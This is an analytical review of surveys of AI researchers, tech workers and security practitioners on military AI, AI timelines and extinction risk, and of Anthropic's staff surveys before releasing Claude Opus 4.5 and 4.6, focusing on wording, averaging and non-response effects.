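Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. They e-mailed 3,030 people in September and October 2019 and offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card. Of those e-mailed, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire. The respondents worked in many countries, and 80% had university posts.

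*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of people in American companies, conducted for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The title quotes one respondent's reason to work for the Pentagon and another's reason not to. CSET researchers searched LinkedIn for people with AI skills in six US metropolitan areas and e-mailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Of these, 160 (4%) replied.

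### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

Zhang and her colleagues asked each respondent about two uses of AI, chosen at random from three. Respondents said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country developing the technology for its armed forces or, in the case of surveillance, for its intelligence agencies.

| Use | Oppose | Neither | Support | Don't know or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
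| Lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Surveillance | 41% | 26% | 28% | 5% |
| Logistics | 14% | 36% | 44% | 6% |

Fifty-eight percent of respondents strongly opposed work on the weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. Among people who gave an opinion, the median respondent strongly opposed work on the weapons but was neutral about the other two uses.

Most respondents opposed one kind of military work, but three times as many supported work on logistics as opposed it, so the results do not show that AI researchers oppose military work in general. Averaging the three results would not measure their overall opinion, because the average would depend on how many weapons and how many supply systems the survey included.

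Each respondent saw a random selection of uses, so the gap between 74% and 14% must come from the uses themselves or from how the questionnaire described them. The questionnaire defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them. Some respondents may have pictured a drone that hunts people, and others a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, much as the Chicago voters of 1945 may have pictured different "military demonstrations". The list also left out software that identifies possible targets for a person to approve, which many researchers might place between weapons and logistics.

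It is less certain that the results apply to everyone the team e-mailed. About 438 people, or 14% of those e-mailed, reached these questions, so the non-response bounds for the 74% are 11% and 96%. The team looked up public information about a random sample of 446 people who had not replied, and found that they were less likely than respondents to work in universities (68% compared with 80%) and had published more influential work. The difference in where they worked probably had little effect on the weapons result, because respondents in universities and in industry opposed the weapons almost equally. Respondents in industry were more opposed to surveillance than those in universities, so a sample with more people from industry might have shown more opposition to it.

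The questions were also about developing a technology, not using it. Physicists in 1986 were much more willing to support research on missile defence than its deployment, and AI researchers may make a similar distinction.

### From disapproval to resignation

Zhang and colleagues then asked respondents who opposed work on a use which actions from a list they would take if their own organisation decided to research it. The table shows the main results as shares of everyone asked about each use, including those who did not oppose it.

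| Action | Weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 55% | 29% | 10% |
| Express concern to a superior | 51% | 29% | 9% |
| Sign a petition | 45% | 25% | 7% |
| Join a public protest | 29% | 13% | 3% |
| Speak out publicly | 25% | 14% | 3% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 31% | 11% | 2% |

Far fewer respondents said they would resign over autonomous weapons than disapproved of them. The 31% who chose resignation are hard to interpret because the option also included threatening to resign, which is a much smaller sacrifice. That may be why more respondents chose it than chose to speak out publicly. Among only those who opposed the weapons, the figure is 42%.

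The figures for the milder actions may be too low, because people who were neutral about others developing autonomous weapons never saw the list, and some of them might have refused to do the work themselves. The figures for the more drastic actions are probably too high, because respondents did not have to act on their answers. University researchers may also have thought their department was unlikely ever to decide to build such a weapon.

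Among respondents, 59% supported Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, 9% opposed it and 23% did neither. The questionnaire mentioned that some Google employees had voiced ethical concerns but gave no argument for staying in the project, which may have raised support for the withdrawal.

### Working for the Pentagon

In its main question, CSET asked people whether they felt negative, neutral or positive about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, without specifying what the AI would be used for. Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative.

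Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that most AI experts were "positive or neutral", and CSET gave the combined figure as 78% on its website. Both statements are accurate, but adding the neutral answers to the negative ones instead gives about 62%.

Because so few people replied, the 38% has non-response bounds of 1% and 98%. To test whether the subject was putting people off, Aiken and colleagues sent some invitations that did not mention defence or security. This made no clear difference to the response rate, but they acknowledge that respondents may still have held different attitudes from those who did not reply.

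The survey also included an experiment in which 118 respondents each read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help disaster relief in the United States, 86% (18 of 21) were willing to work on it. For a similar project with allies abroad, the figure was 81%. Only 42% (8 of 19) were willing to work on headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. Although the groups were small, the researchers found that the difference between the relief and battlefield projects was unlikely to be due to chance. A headset is not itself a weapon, so even fewer respondents might have been willing to work on autonomous weapons.

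Across all five contracts, 64% were willing to do the work, but that figure depends on the mix of projects, two of which were for disaster relief. CSET later wrote that its survey and a second one had found most technology professionals "comfortable and willing" to work on Pentagon projects. The 64% figure supports "willing", but "comfortable" overstates the results of a survey in which 38% were positive about such work.

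In an early version of the survey, the 42 people who answered were more positive about accepting Pentagon grants for basic research than for applied research. In a separate question, a majority of respondents said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if the money were only for basic research.

Few respondents considered resigning, protesting or speaking out against any of the five contracts. This is consistent with the 31% in the earlier survey who would resign or threaten to resign, because none of the contracts was for autonomous weapons. The two surveys also listed different actions. CSET's respondents could choose asking to join the project, and 36% did. Zhang and her colleagues showed their list only to opponents, and it contained only forms of resistance apart from "nothing" and "other".

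People who had worked on Pentagon projects were more positive about them, but as with the survey on nuclear waste, the answers do not show why.

### The letter "We Will Not Be Divided"

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about particular uses of AI, so counting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as simply for or against military AI would misdescribe his position. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published on 26 February, he wrote that the Pentagon already used the company's AI model, Claude, extensively for work such as intelligence analysis, and he supported that work. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of US citizens, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon rejected those limits on 27 February.

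Employees of two of Anthropic's rivals, Google and OpenAI, supported the company in an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers asked their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*.

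The number of Google and OpenAI employees who signed the open letter rose quickly. An early count by The Decoder gave 175 at Google and nearly 50 at OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on 27 February. By the next day it was 666 (573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI), according to the blog report *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 on 10 March.

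Google employs well over 100,000 people, so its 573 signers were less than 1% of its staff. OpenAI is much smaller, and its 93 signers probably made up a larger share. But neither share measures support for the letter. Many Google employees have nothing to do with AI models, and some may never have heard of the letter.

The rapid growth shows that little can be inferred from a missing signature. More than 400 people signed between the early count and 28 February, and it is unlikely that they had all just changed their minds. In the 2019 survey, too, only 61% of respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons said they would sign a petition if their own organisation took up such work. If the same was true at Google and OpenAI, about four in ten of those who objected to such weapons would not have signed. Fear for their jobs may have deterred people less than in some petitions, because signers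 could stay anonymous in public, although the organisers checked that they were current employees.

The letter also made two demands, one about autonomous weapons and one about domestic mass surveillance, so an employee who objected only to autonomous weapons could not sign for that demand alone. In 2019, opposition to work on weapons was much more common than opposition to work on surveillance. But because the letter was about domestic mass surveillance, people who accepted other kinds of surveillance may still have signed it.

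People who sign a letter may not fully agree with it. A research scientist who has since left Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, organised a separate letter asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose any deal that crossed similar lines. The organiser said about 250 people signed. According to a footnote, many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they asked for protection only for Americans because they thought that request was more likely to succeed. In April the same scientist was one of more than 600 employees who signed a letter against all classified AI contracts. He thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but preferred it to having no line.

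A poll might have served one purpose of "We Will Not Be Divided" better. The organisers thought the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in a blog post by Reece, 2026). A poll of staff at both companies would have shown where the others stood, including those who disagreed. But the organisers also wanted to create solidarity, and a poll could have revealed less support than they hoped for.

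### A members' poll that did not take place

The former Google DeepMind scientist also describes a plan to poll the members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded in 2024, about the dispute. His account gives only one side. He had pressed the association to support Anthropic and was angry when it did not, and he says readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations.

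According to him, the association was holding a conference in Paris on 25 February, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Stuart Russell, the AI researcher who chairs its steering committee, said there that the association was likely to poll its members. He hoped to publish a news release saying that "92% (or whatever it turns out to be)" agreed that Anthropic should not have to do what it did not want to do. The interim executive director told the audience that the association would ask members for their opinions, and that anyone who had not yet joined could go to the membership desk. The scientist paid $75 to join so that he could vote.

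No poll followed, and the association made no statement. The scientist says the director gave him changing reasons. One was apparently a lack of time, and another was that Anthropic had by then made its own statement. The lack of time is plausible, because Russell had said the poll would go ahead only if there was time. The scientist replies that the dispute lasted weeks after the deadline, and that Google did not sign its agreement with the Pentagon until late April. He later asked for his membership fee back, and the association returned it.

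The director had told the scientist beforehand that Russell would sign a statement on the association's behalf if two thirds of the members agreed, and otherwise only in his own name. This was the plan's one clear strength, because nobody could then choose the threshold to suit the result. But Russell had suggested a figure of 92% before anyone voted, so members knew what answer he expected. People could also join just before the vote, so many of those voting might have joined because of this dispute.

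The proposed question was about a company's freedom to refuse, and a member could have agreed with it while favouring autonomous weapons. A survey of the American public also focused on companies. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults during the dispute for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank. Of these, 67% said that technology companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even when the government disagrees, and 53% said that companies should have the right to keep their AI out of applications such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Neither question measured how many Americans wanted their government to have such weapons.

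### What national security practitioners said

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 people who work on the government's side of decisions about military AI, including policymakers, military planners and technical experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which also took part in the project. The researchers asked about the military use of AI, what limits it should have in a conflict, when very advanced systems might arrive, and whether people could lose control of them.

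The name of the project, the AI Risk Barometer, is partly a reference to Arthur Compton, who asked for the Chicago poll in 1945. According to the foreword, in 1942 he had to estimate the chance that an atomic explosion would set fire to the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go on. Respondents to the survey likewise estimated the risk of a catastrophe from AI and then said how much risk they would accept, which separated their factual judgements from their preferences.

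A majority of respondents estimated the risk to be at least as high as the most they would accept. That majority includes anyone whose estimate equalled their limit, who may have found the risk just acceptable.

The foreword also reports that the practitioners leaned towards caution when weighing safety against speed of development, and would not give priority to building general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. These answers are about developing AI in general, and a practitioner could give them and still want the armed forces to have a particular autonomous weapon soon. They therefore cannot be compared with the 74% of AI researchers who opposed work on such weapons in 2019.

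In the foreword, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that they chose the sample size so that the group would not lean too far in either direction. Sample size alone cannot ensure this, because the balance depends on whom the organisers invited and who accepted.

Zhang and colleagues compared AI researchers with the American public, using a 2018 survey of the public that had included similar questions. Respondents rated how much they trusted the US military to handle AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. The public's average rating was 1.56, while the average among the 56 researchers working in the United States who rated the military was 0.73.

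## How wording and averaging change AI researchers' forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, conducts the longest-running surveys of AI researchers. Since 2016 it has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match human abilities and what will follow. Most of its questions ask for forecasts, which inform decisions about whether to use a technology but don't settle them. The questions about autonomous weapons asked for preferences instead.

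AI Impacts often randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question, so its surveys directly measure how much the wording matters.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the October 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They e-mailed everyone they could trace who had published in 2022 at five major conferences or in one journal, and offered most of them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

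### Asking for a date

The main forecast concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and her colleagues defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

Half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years would pass before the chance of the event reached each. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the chance that the event would happen within each. Someone who sees an even chance within 20 years could express that in either format, so the two groups should have given similar forecasts. But the forecasts from people who supplied years reached an even chance after 17 years,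 compared with 34 years for people who supplied probabilities.

Grace and colleagues had seen the same effect in earlier surveys. They do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, which produced the published date of 2047.

Some respondents answered questions about occupations instead of tasks. In these questions, "full automation of labor" meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

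| What machines can do | What respondents supplied | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Years | 2040 |
| Every task | Probabilities | 2057 |
| Every task | Both forms combined | 2047 |
| Every occupation | Both forms combined | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. It should have been no later, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. A government that saw only the date for tasks might prepare for an event within the careers of people already at work, while one that saw only the date for occupations might leave the preparation to later generations.

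The gap between the two groups' forecasts is too large to be due to chance, but their questionnaires differed in several ways. Only the tasks questionnaire included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations first considered four specific jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. Grace and her colleagues also suspect that some people took the occupations question to be about adoption, despite the instructions. They would have to change one difference at a time to find out which mattered.

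Some changes in wording make little difference. In the same survey, half of the respondents who were asked about AI safety research saw a definition with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave almost identical answers, and 70% of respondents across both groups wanted society to give such research more priority.

### Combining the answers into one date

The 2047 date is easy to mistake for the date that the middle researcher gave. It comes from a longer calculation.

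Each respondent supplied three points, for example a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of smooth curve, to each person's points. The curve gives that person's probability for every future year. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually passes close to the three points without hitting them exactly.

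They then averaged the curves. If *F*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's probability that the event will have happened by year *t*, and there are *N* respondents, the combined probability is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*, where *n* = *N*.

The published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers see an even chance of an AI milestone by 2035, 2045 and 2200 respectively. The median of their dates is 2045, and the mean is 2093. Averaging their probabilities for each year gives a third answer. The last researcher sees almost no chance this century, so the average reaches 50% only when the other two probabilities add up to about 150%, for instance 90% and 60%, which happens some years after 2045. If the last researcher had answered "never", the mean date would be meaningless, but the averaged probabilities would hardly change. In the actual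 survey, the team recorded "never" as 100 million years and found that the exact number made no difference.

Averaging can also put a noticeable chance on a very early date that most respondents thought nearly impossible. The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 42% would also average 10%, though their median is 2%.

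In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts and found that the choice of curve family had a minimal effect on the combined forecast, but taking the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean had a large one. He had very little confidence, though, that the median was better. He also suggested summarising the results by treating tasks and occupations as a single question, which would give neither 2047 nor 2116.

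### The chance of extinction

Near the end of the 2023 survey, respondents gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment would include people surviving but permanently losing control of their future. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. In an earlier question, all respondents had assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

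| Outcome | Number who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. On the earlier question, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

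The answers about control are logically inconsistent with those in the first row. Losing control is only one way AI could destroy humanity, since people might also use AI to build a terrible weapon. Destruction through loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than destruction by AI in general, but its median estimate was twice as high and its mean three points higher. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between the means in groups this large, and the 2022 answers showed the same pattern. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

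The last row is odd for the opposite reason. "Extremely bad" outcomes include extinction and may include other disasters, so their mean probability should be at least as high as extinction's, but it was much lower. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably held down the highest answers.

The choice of question also affects whether researchers' concern appears to have fallen. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the mean answers to the two extinction questions that AI Impacts asked in both years hardly changed.

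Other wordings might have moved the answers much further. Grace and her colleagues cite a study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated extinction-level risks from AI. Their estimates varied by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts has not given its respondents such examples. The team thinks AI researchers' training with numbers might make them less easily swayed, but only an experiment could confirm this.

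### Why the mean is three times the median

In the first row of the table, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. If nine researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, the median is 5% and the mean is 6%. If the two highest answers were 50% and 70% instead of 10% and 20%, the mean would rise to 16%, but the median would still be 5% because the middle answer would be the same.

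The median alone hides the two people who became much more worried, and the mean alone hides that six of the nine still say 5% or less. Publishing the share of respondents above a few levels, such as 10% and 25%, avoids both problems, but the wording needs to show whether each share includes people who answered exactly that level. Grace and her colleagues mostly write "at least" 10% but once write "greater than" 10%. Many people answer with round numbers, so the two shares could be quite different.

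### From a headline back to the respondents

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* covered the 2023 survey. The 5% matches the median answer to both the most general extinction question (1,321 respondents) and the question about the next 100 years (655 respondents). But the article opens by describing AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, which is closest to the question about control, where the median was 10% (661 respondents). The headline also omits disempowerment, and "researchers say" suggests an agreement that did not exist.

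A similar headline about the 2022 survey, "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that we lose control of AI and die out," would have rested on far fewer people. That survey had 738 respondents, but only 149 answered the general extinction question (median 5%) and 162 the one about control (median 10%). AI Impacts chose the 162 at random, so they fairly represent the people who took the survey, but the sampling margin of error for a share near one half is still about 8 points.

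Some critics concluded that most respondents had skipped the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that they misunderstood the design. In 2023, at least 95% of the people who took the survey answered one of the three versions of the extinction question, and an average of 96% of those shown an ordinary question answered it. Journalists who quote the result for one version should still say how many people answered it.

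### The 85% who did not reply

Critics have a stronger case when they object to non-response. Of those who answered, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered. People who worry about AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on such a survey than people who think the subject is silly.

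Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". But the invitation included some of their names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys, so recipients could have guessed more. The team then looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The low response from industry probably had little effect on the extinction results, because respondents in industry and in universities had the same median, 5%.

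Grace points out in the *FAQ* that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of fear of AI, so this is good evidence that the 5% median did not come from campaigners.

It is less clear how closely worry is related to having thought about the subject. In one table of the 2024 paper, 71% of respondents who had thought about it a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. In another, those who had thought more gave the same outcome a median chance of 5%. If both tables describe the same people, one must be wrong, because the first implies a median above 10%.

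Grace knows of a few researchers who refused because they reject the whole idea. A tiny informal poll suggested that people who refused because of their opinions might make up around 10% of non-respondents, though she thinks that is too high. Even if it is right, the median on the question about long-run outcomes would stay at 5%, because 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the other non-respondents think like the respondents, about one non-respondent in six would have to be a firm sceptic before that share fell below half. The 10% median on the control question could change much more easily, because only 51% gave 10% or more. It would fall below 10% if just 3% of non-respondents were firm sceptics.

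Answers from a volunteer audience suggest how large the effect of self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the general extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. They also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered more than two years later. Still, if people like them had dominated the 2023 survey, its median would probably have been higher than 5%.

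Self-selection could also make the forecast dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Neither the vague invitation nor the payment would prevent this if optimists are more likely to become AI researchers.

### How fast should AI advance?

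One question in the 2023 survey came closer to a decision about whether to use the technology. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future".

| Rate of progress | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 84.4% |
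| Much faster | 15.6% | 100% |

The most common answer was "somewhat slower". But in total, 38% of respondents chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one, and the median respondent chose the current speed. Supporters of a slowdown, its opponents and those who favor the current speed could therefore each cite a correct result, as people with different views could after the Chicago poll of 1945.

The question also told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would take the lead. Someone who chose "somewhat slower" may still oppose their own company or country slowing down alone. The question had no option to stop and did not cover whether a particular system should be released.

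In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% thought development of the most advanced systems should slow down. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" it. This was probably the same poll. If so, the majority depends on combining those who wanted to slow down with those who wanted to stop, and 103 answers are too few to establish a narrow majority among AI researchers.

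### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey was announced as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although AI Impacts' 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian press, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, but kept only 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The authors think that researchers at the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased systems, are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names.

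| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Over eight years, the forecast date for tasks moved 19 years earlier, but asking about occupations instead of tasks still makes the date 56 years later. The trend is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same, so any distortion from the wording may be similar each time. In 2023, AI Impacts began inviting people from six sources instead of two conferences, but respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

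Portfolio correctly reports that the forecast wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18, but eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the surveys.

From 2023 to 2024, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this when people answer in round numbers. The share of respondents who said 10% or more may have risen from slightly under half to slightly over half, which would be enough to double the median.

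Respondents were evenly split on the pace of progress, with 34% preferring faster progress, 34% slower progress and 29% the current speed. The share preferring "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

Portfolio also mentions a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main concern in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or future. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers rated a list that included a catastrophe caused by AI, and 43% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can take a danger seriously and still worry more about something else.

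### Have the forecasts come true?

There seems to be no published scoring of the AI Impacts series, and most of its dates are still in the future.

In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2025. Machines could not do so by then, but this one result is only weak evidence about the forecast's quality, because an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

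Forecasts about narrower tasks are a better test of accuracy. In 2023 respondents also forecast when AI would be able to do 39 such tasks. The combined forecasts gave at least an even chance by 2028 of AI building a payment website from scratch, and of it producing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work. If the forecasts are sound, roughly half of the tasks should have become feasible by the dates when they were given a 50% chance.

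The 39 forecasts in this test are not 39 independent trials, because a general surge in AI progress would bring many milestones forward together. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. A laboratory could have had the ability for years without using it, so a late demonstration would not prove that an early forecast was wrong.

Changes between surveys are indirect evidence about accuracy. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks became 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. The respondents may have been right to revise their views after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, but if so, the 2022 forecasts were far too late and would have misled anyone who planned around them. The revisions were modest for the narrower milestones. Of the 32 that AI Impacts included in both surveys,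 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier.

Researchers sometimes move their dates later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 that included some people who had also answered in 2016. As a group, these repeat respondents moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change could be due to chance.

Breezy Scroll quotes the critic Émile Torres, who says that polls of AI experts "don't have a good track record", and cites research from 2012 in which experts' long-range predictions were no better than those of non-experts. Grace and her colleagues partly agree, writing that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting and that large wording effects are evidence against accuracy. If a small change in the question moves the answer by decades, at least one answer must be badly wrong.

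In the *FAQ*, Grace gives a reason for running the survey that holds even if every probability in it is wrong. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it destroying humanity, and the survey refutes that claim by showing what researchers believe. A company that wanted to know whether a release was safe would also need the probabilities to be roughly right.

Forecasts for nearer dates can show sooner whether expertise improves accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which questions AI scientists, economists and people with good forecasting records every month. According to Portfolio, the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%.

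## AI companies asking their own staff before a release

The closest current counterpart to the Chicago poll is an AI developer's survey of its own staff about a system it is about to release. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked staff whether each model could do a junior researcher's work. It published the results in its *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany its models.

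### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules, requires extra precautions when a model crosses certain capability thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, is the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk stop working.

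Anthropic had previously used automated tests to rule this out. But according to the card for Opus 4.5, that model roughly reached the scores at which the tests could no longer do so. The tests consisted of short tasks that a junior researcher might face in a day, and a model could do well on them yet still fail to carry a project through several weeks. Anthropic therefore also asked people who had tried the model on their own research. It did so again for Opus 4.6, with a different question and a different mix of staff.

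| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff | 18 | 16 |
| Who they were | Mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | A broader group, including infrastructure and maintenance staff |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior researcher? | Was it more likely than not that three months of better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
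| Yes at first | 0 | 5 |
| Yes in the reported result | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

The 18 people in the first survey spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 and took notes. Two said, with significant caveats, that it could almost completely replace an entry-level researcher, but none thought it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic treated their answers as one piece of evidence among several.

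Anthropic relied more on the second survey. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, and Anthropic wrote in the model's card that the decision on the threshold "rests primarily" on the survey, in which "0 of 16 participants" believed a replacement was possible within three months. The company also called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

### From five to none

At first, 11 of the 16 thought a replacement was unlikely even after three months of improvements, 3 thought it was likely, and 2 thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who thought it was likely or already possible. Several had given other answers that seemed to contradict this view, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became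 more pessimistic on reflection.

Those contradictions were a good reason to check, and Anthropic published the first answers. But the card does not mention any follow-up with the 11 who had said no. If five people could misunderstand the question or change their minds, some of those 11 might have done the same.

Checking only one side's answers can make an accurate count wrong. Suppose eight of the 16 believed the model could do the job and eight did not, but two people on each side misread the question and gave the wrong answer. The first count would still be eight to eight. If the organisers then corrected only the two mistaken yeses, they would report six yeses and ten noes.

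The organisers also knew who had given which answer. An employee who hears from them after giving an inconvenient answer may change it to avoid trouble. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Nobody could have approached the Chicago voters this way, because their ballots apparently carried no names.

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic wrote that some respondents felt Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold if it had sufficiently powerful tools, a view the reported zero does not reflect.

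### A capability, not a release

Anthropic did not ask in either survey whether it should release the model. The staff judged a matter of fact, whereas the Chicago scientists of 1945 chose among courses of action. A researcher who thought Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague might still have been content to see it released with the right precautions, and one who thought it could not might have opposed its release for another reason. Anthropic acknowledged in the same card that the model had outgrown all its tests of hacking ability, and it was less sure than it would have liked that the model fell short of its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The staff survey, as Anthropic describes it, did not cover either subject.

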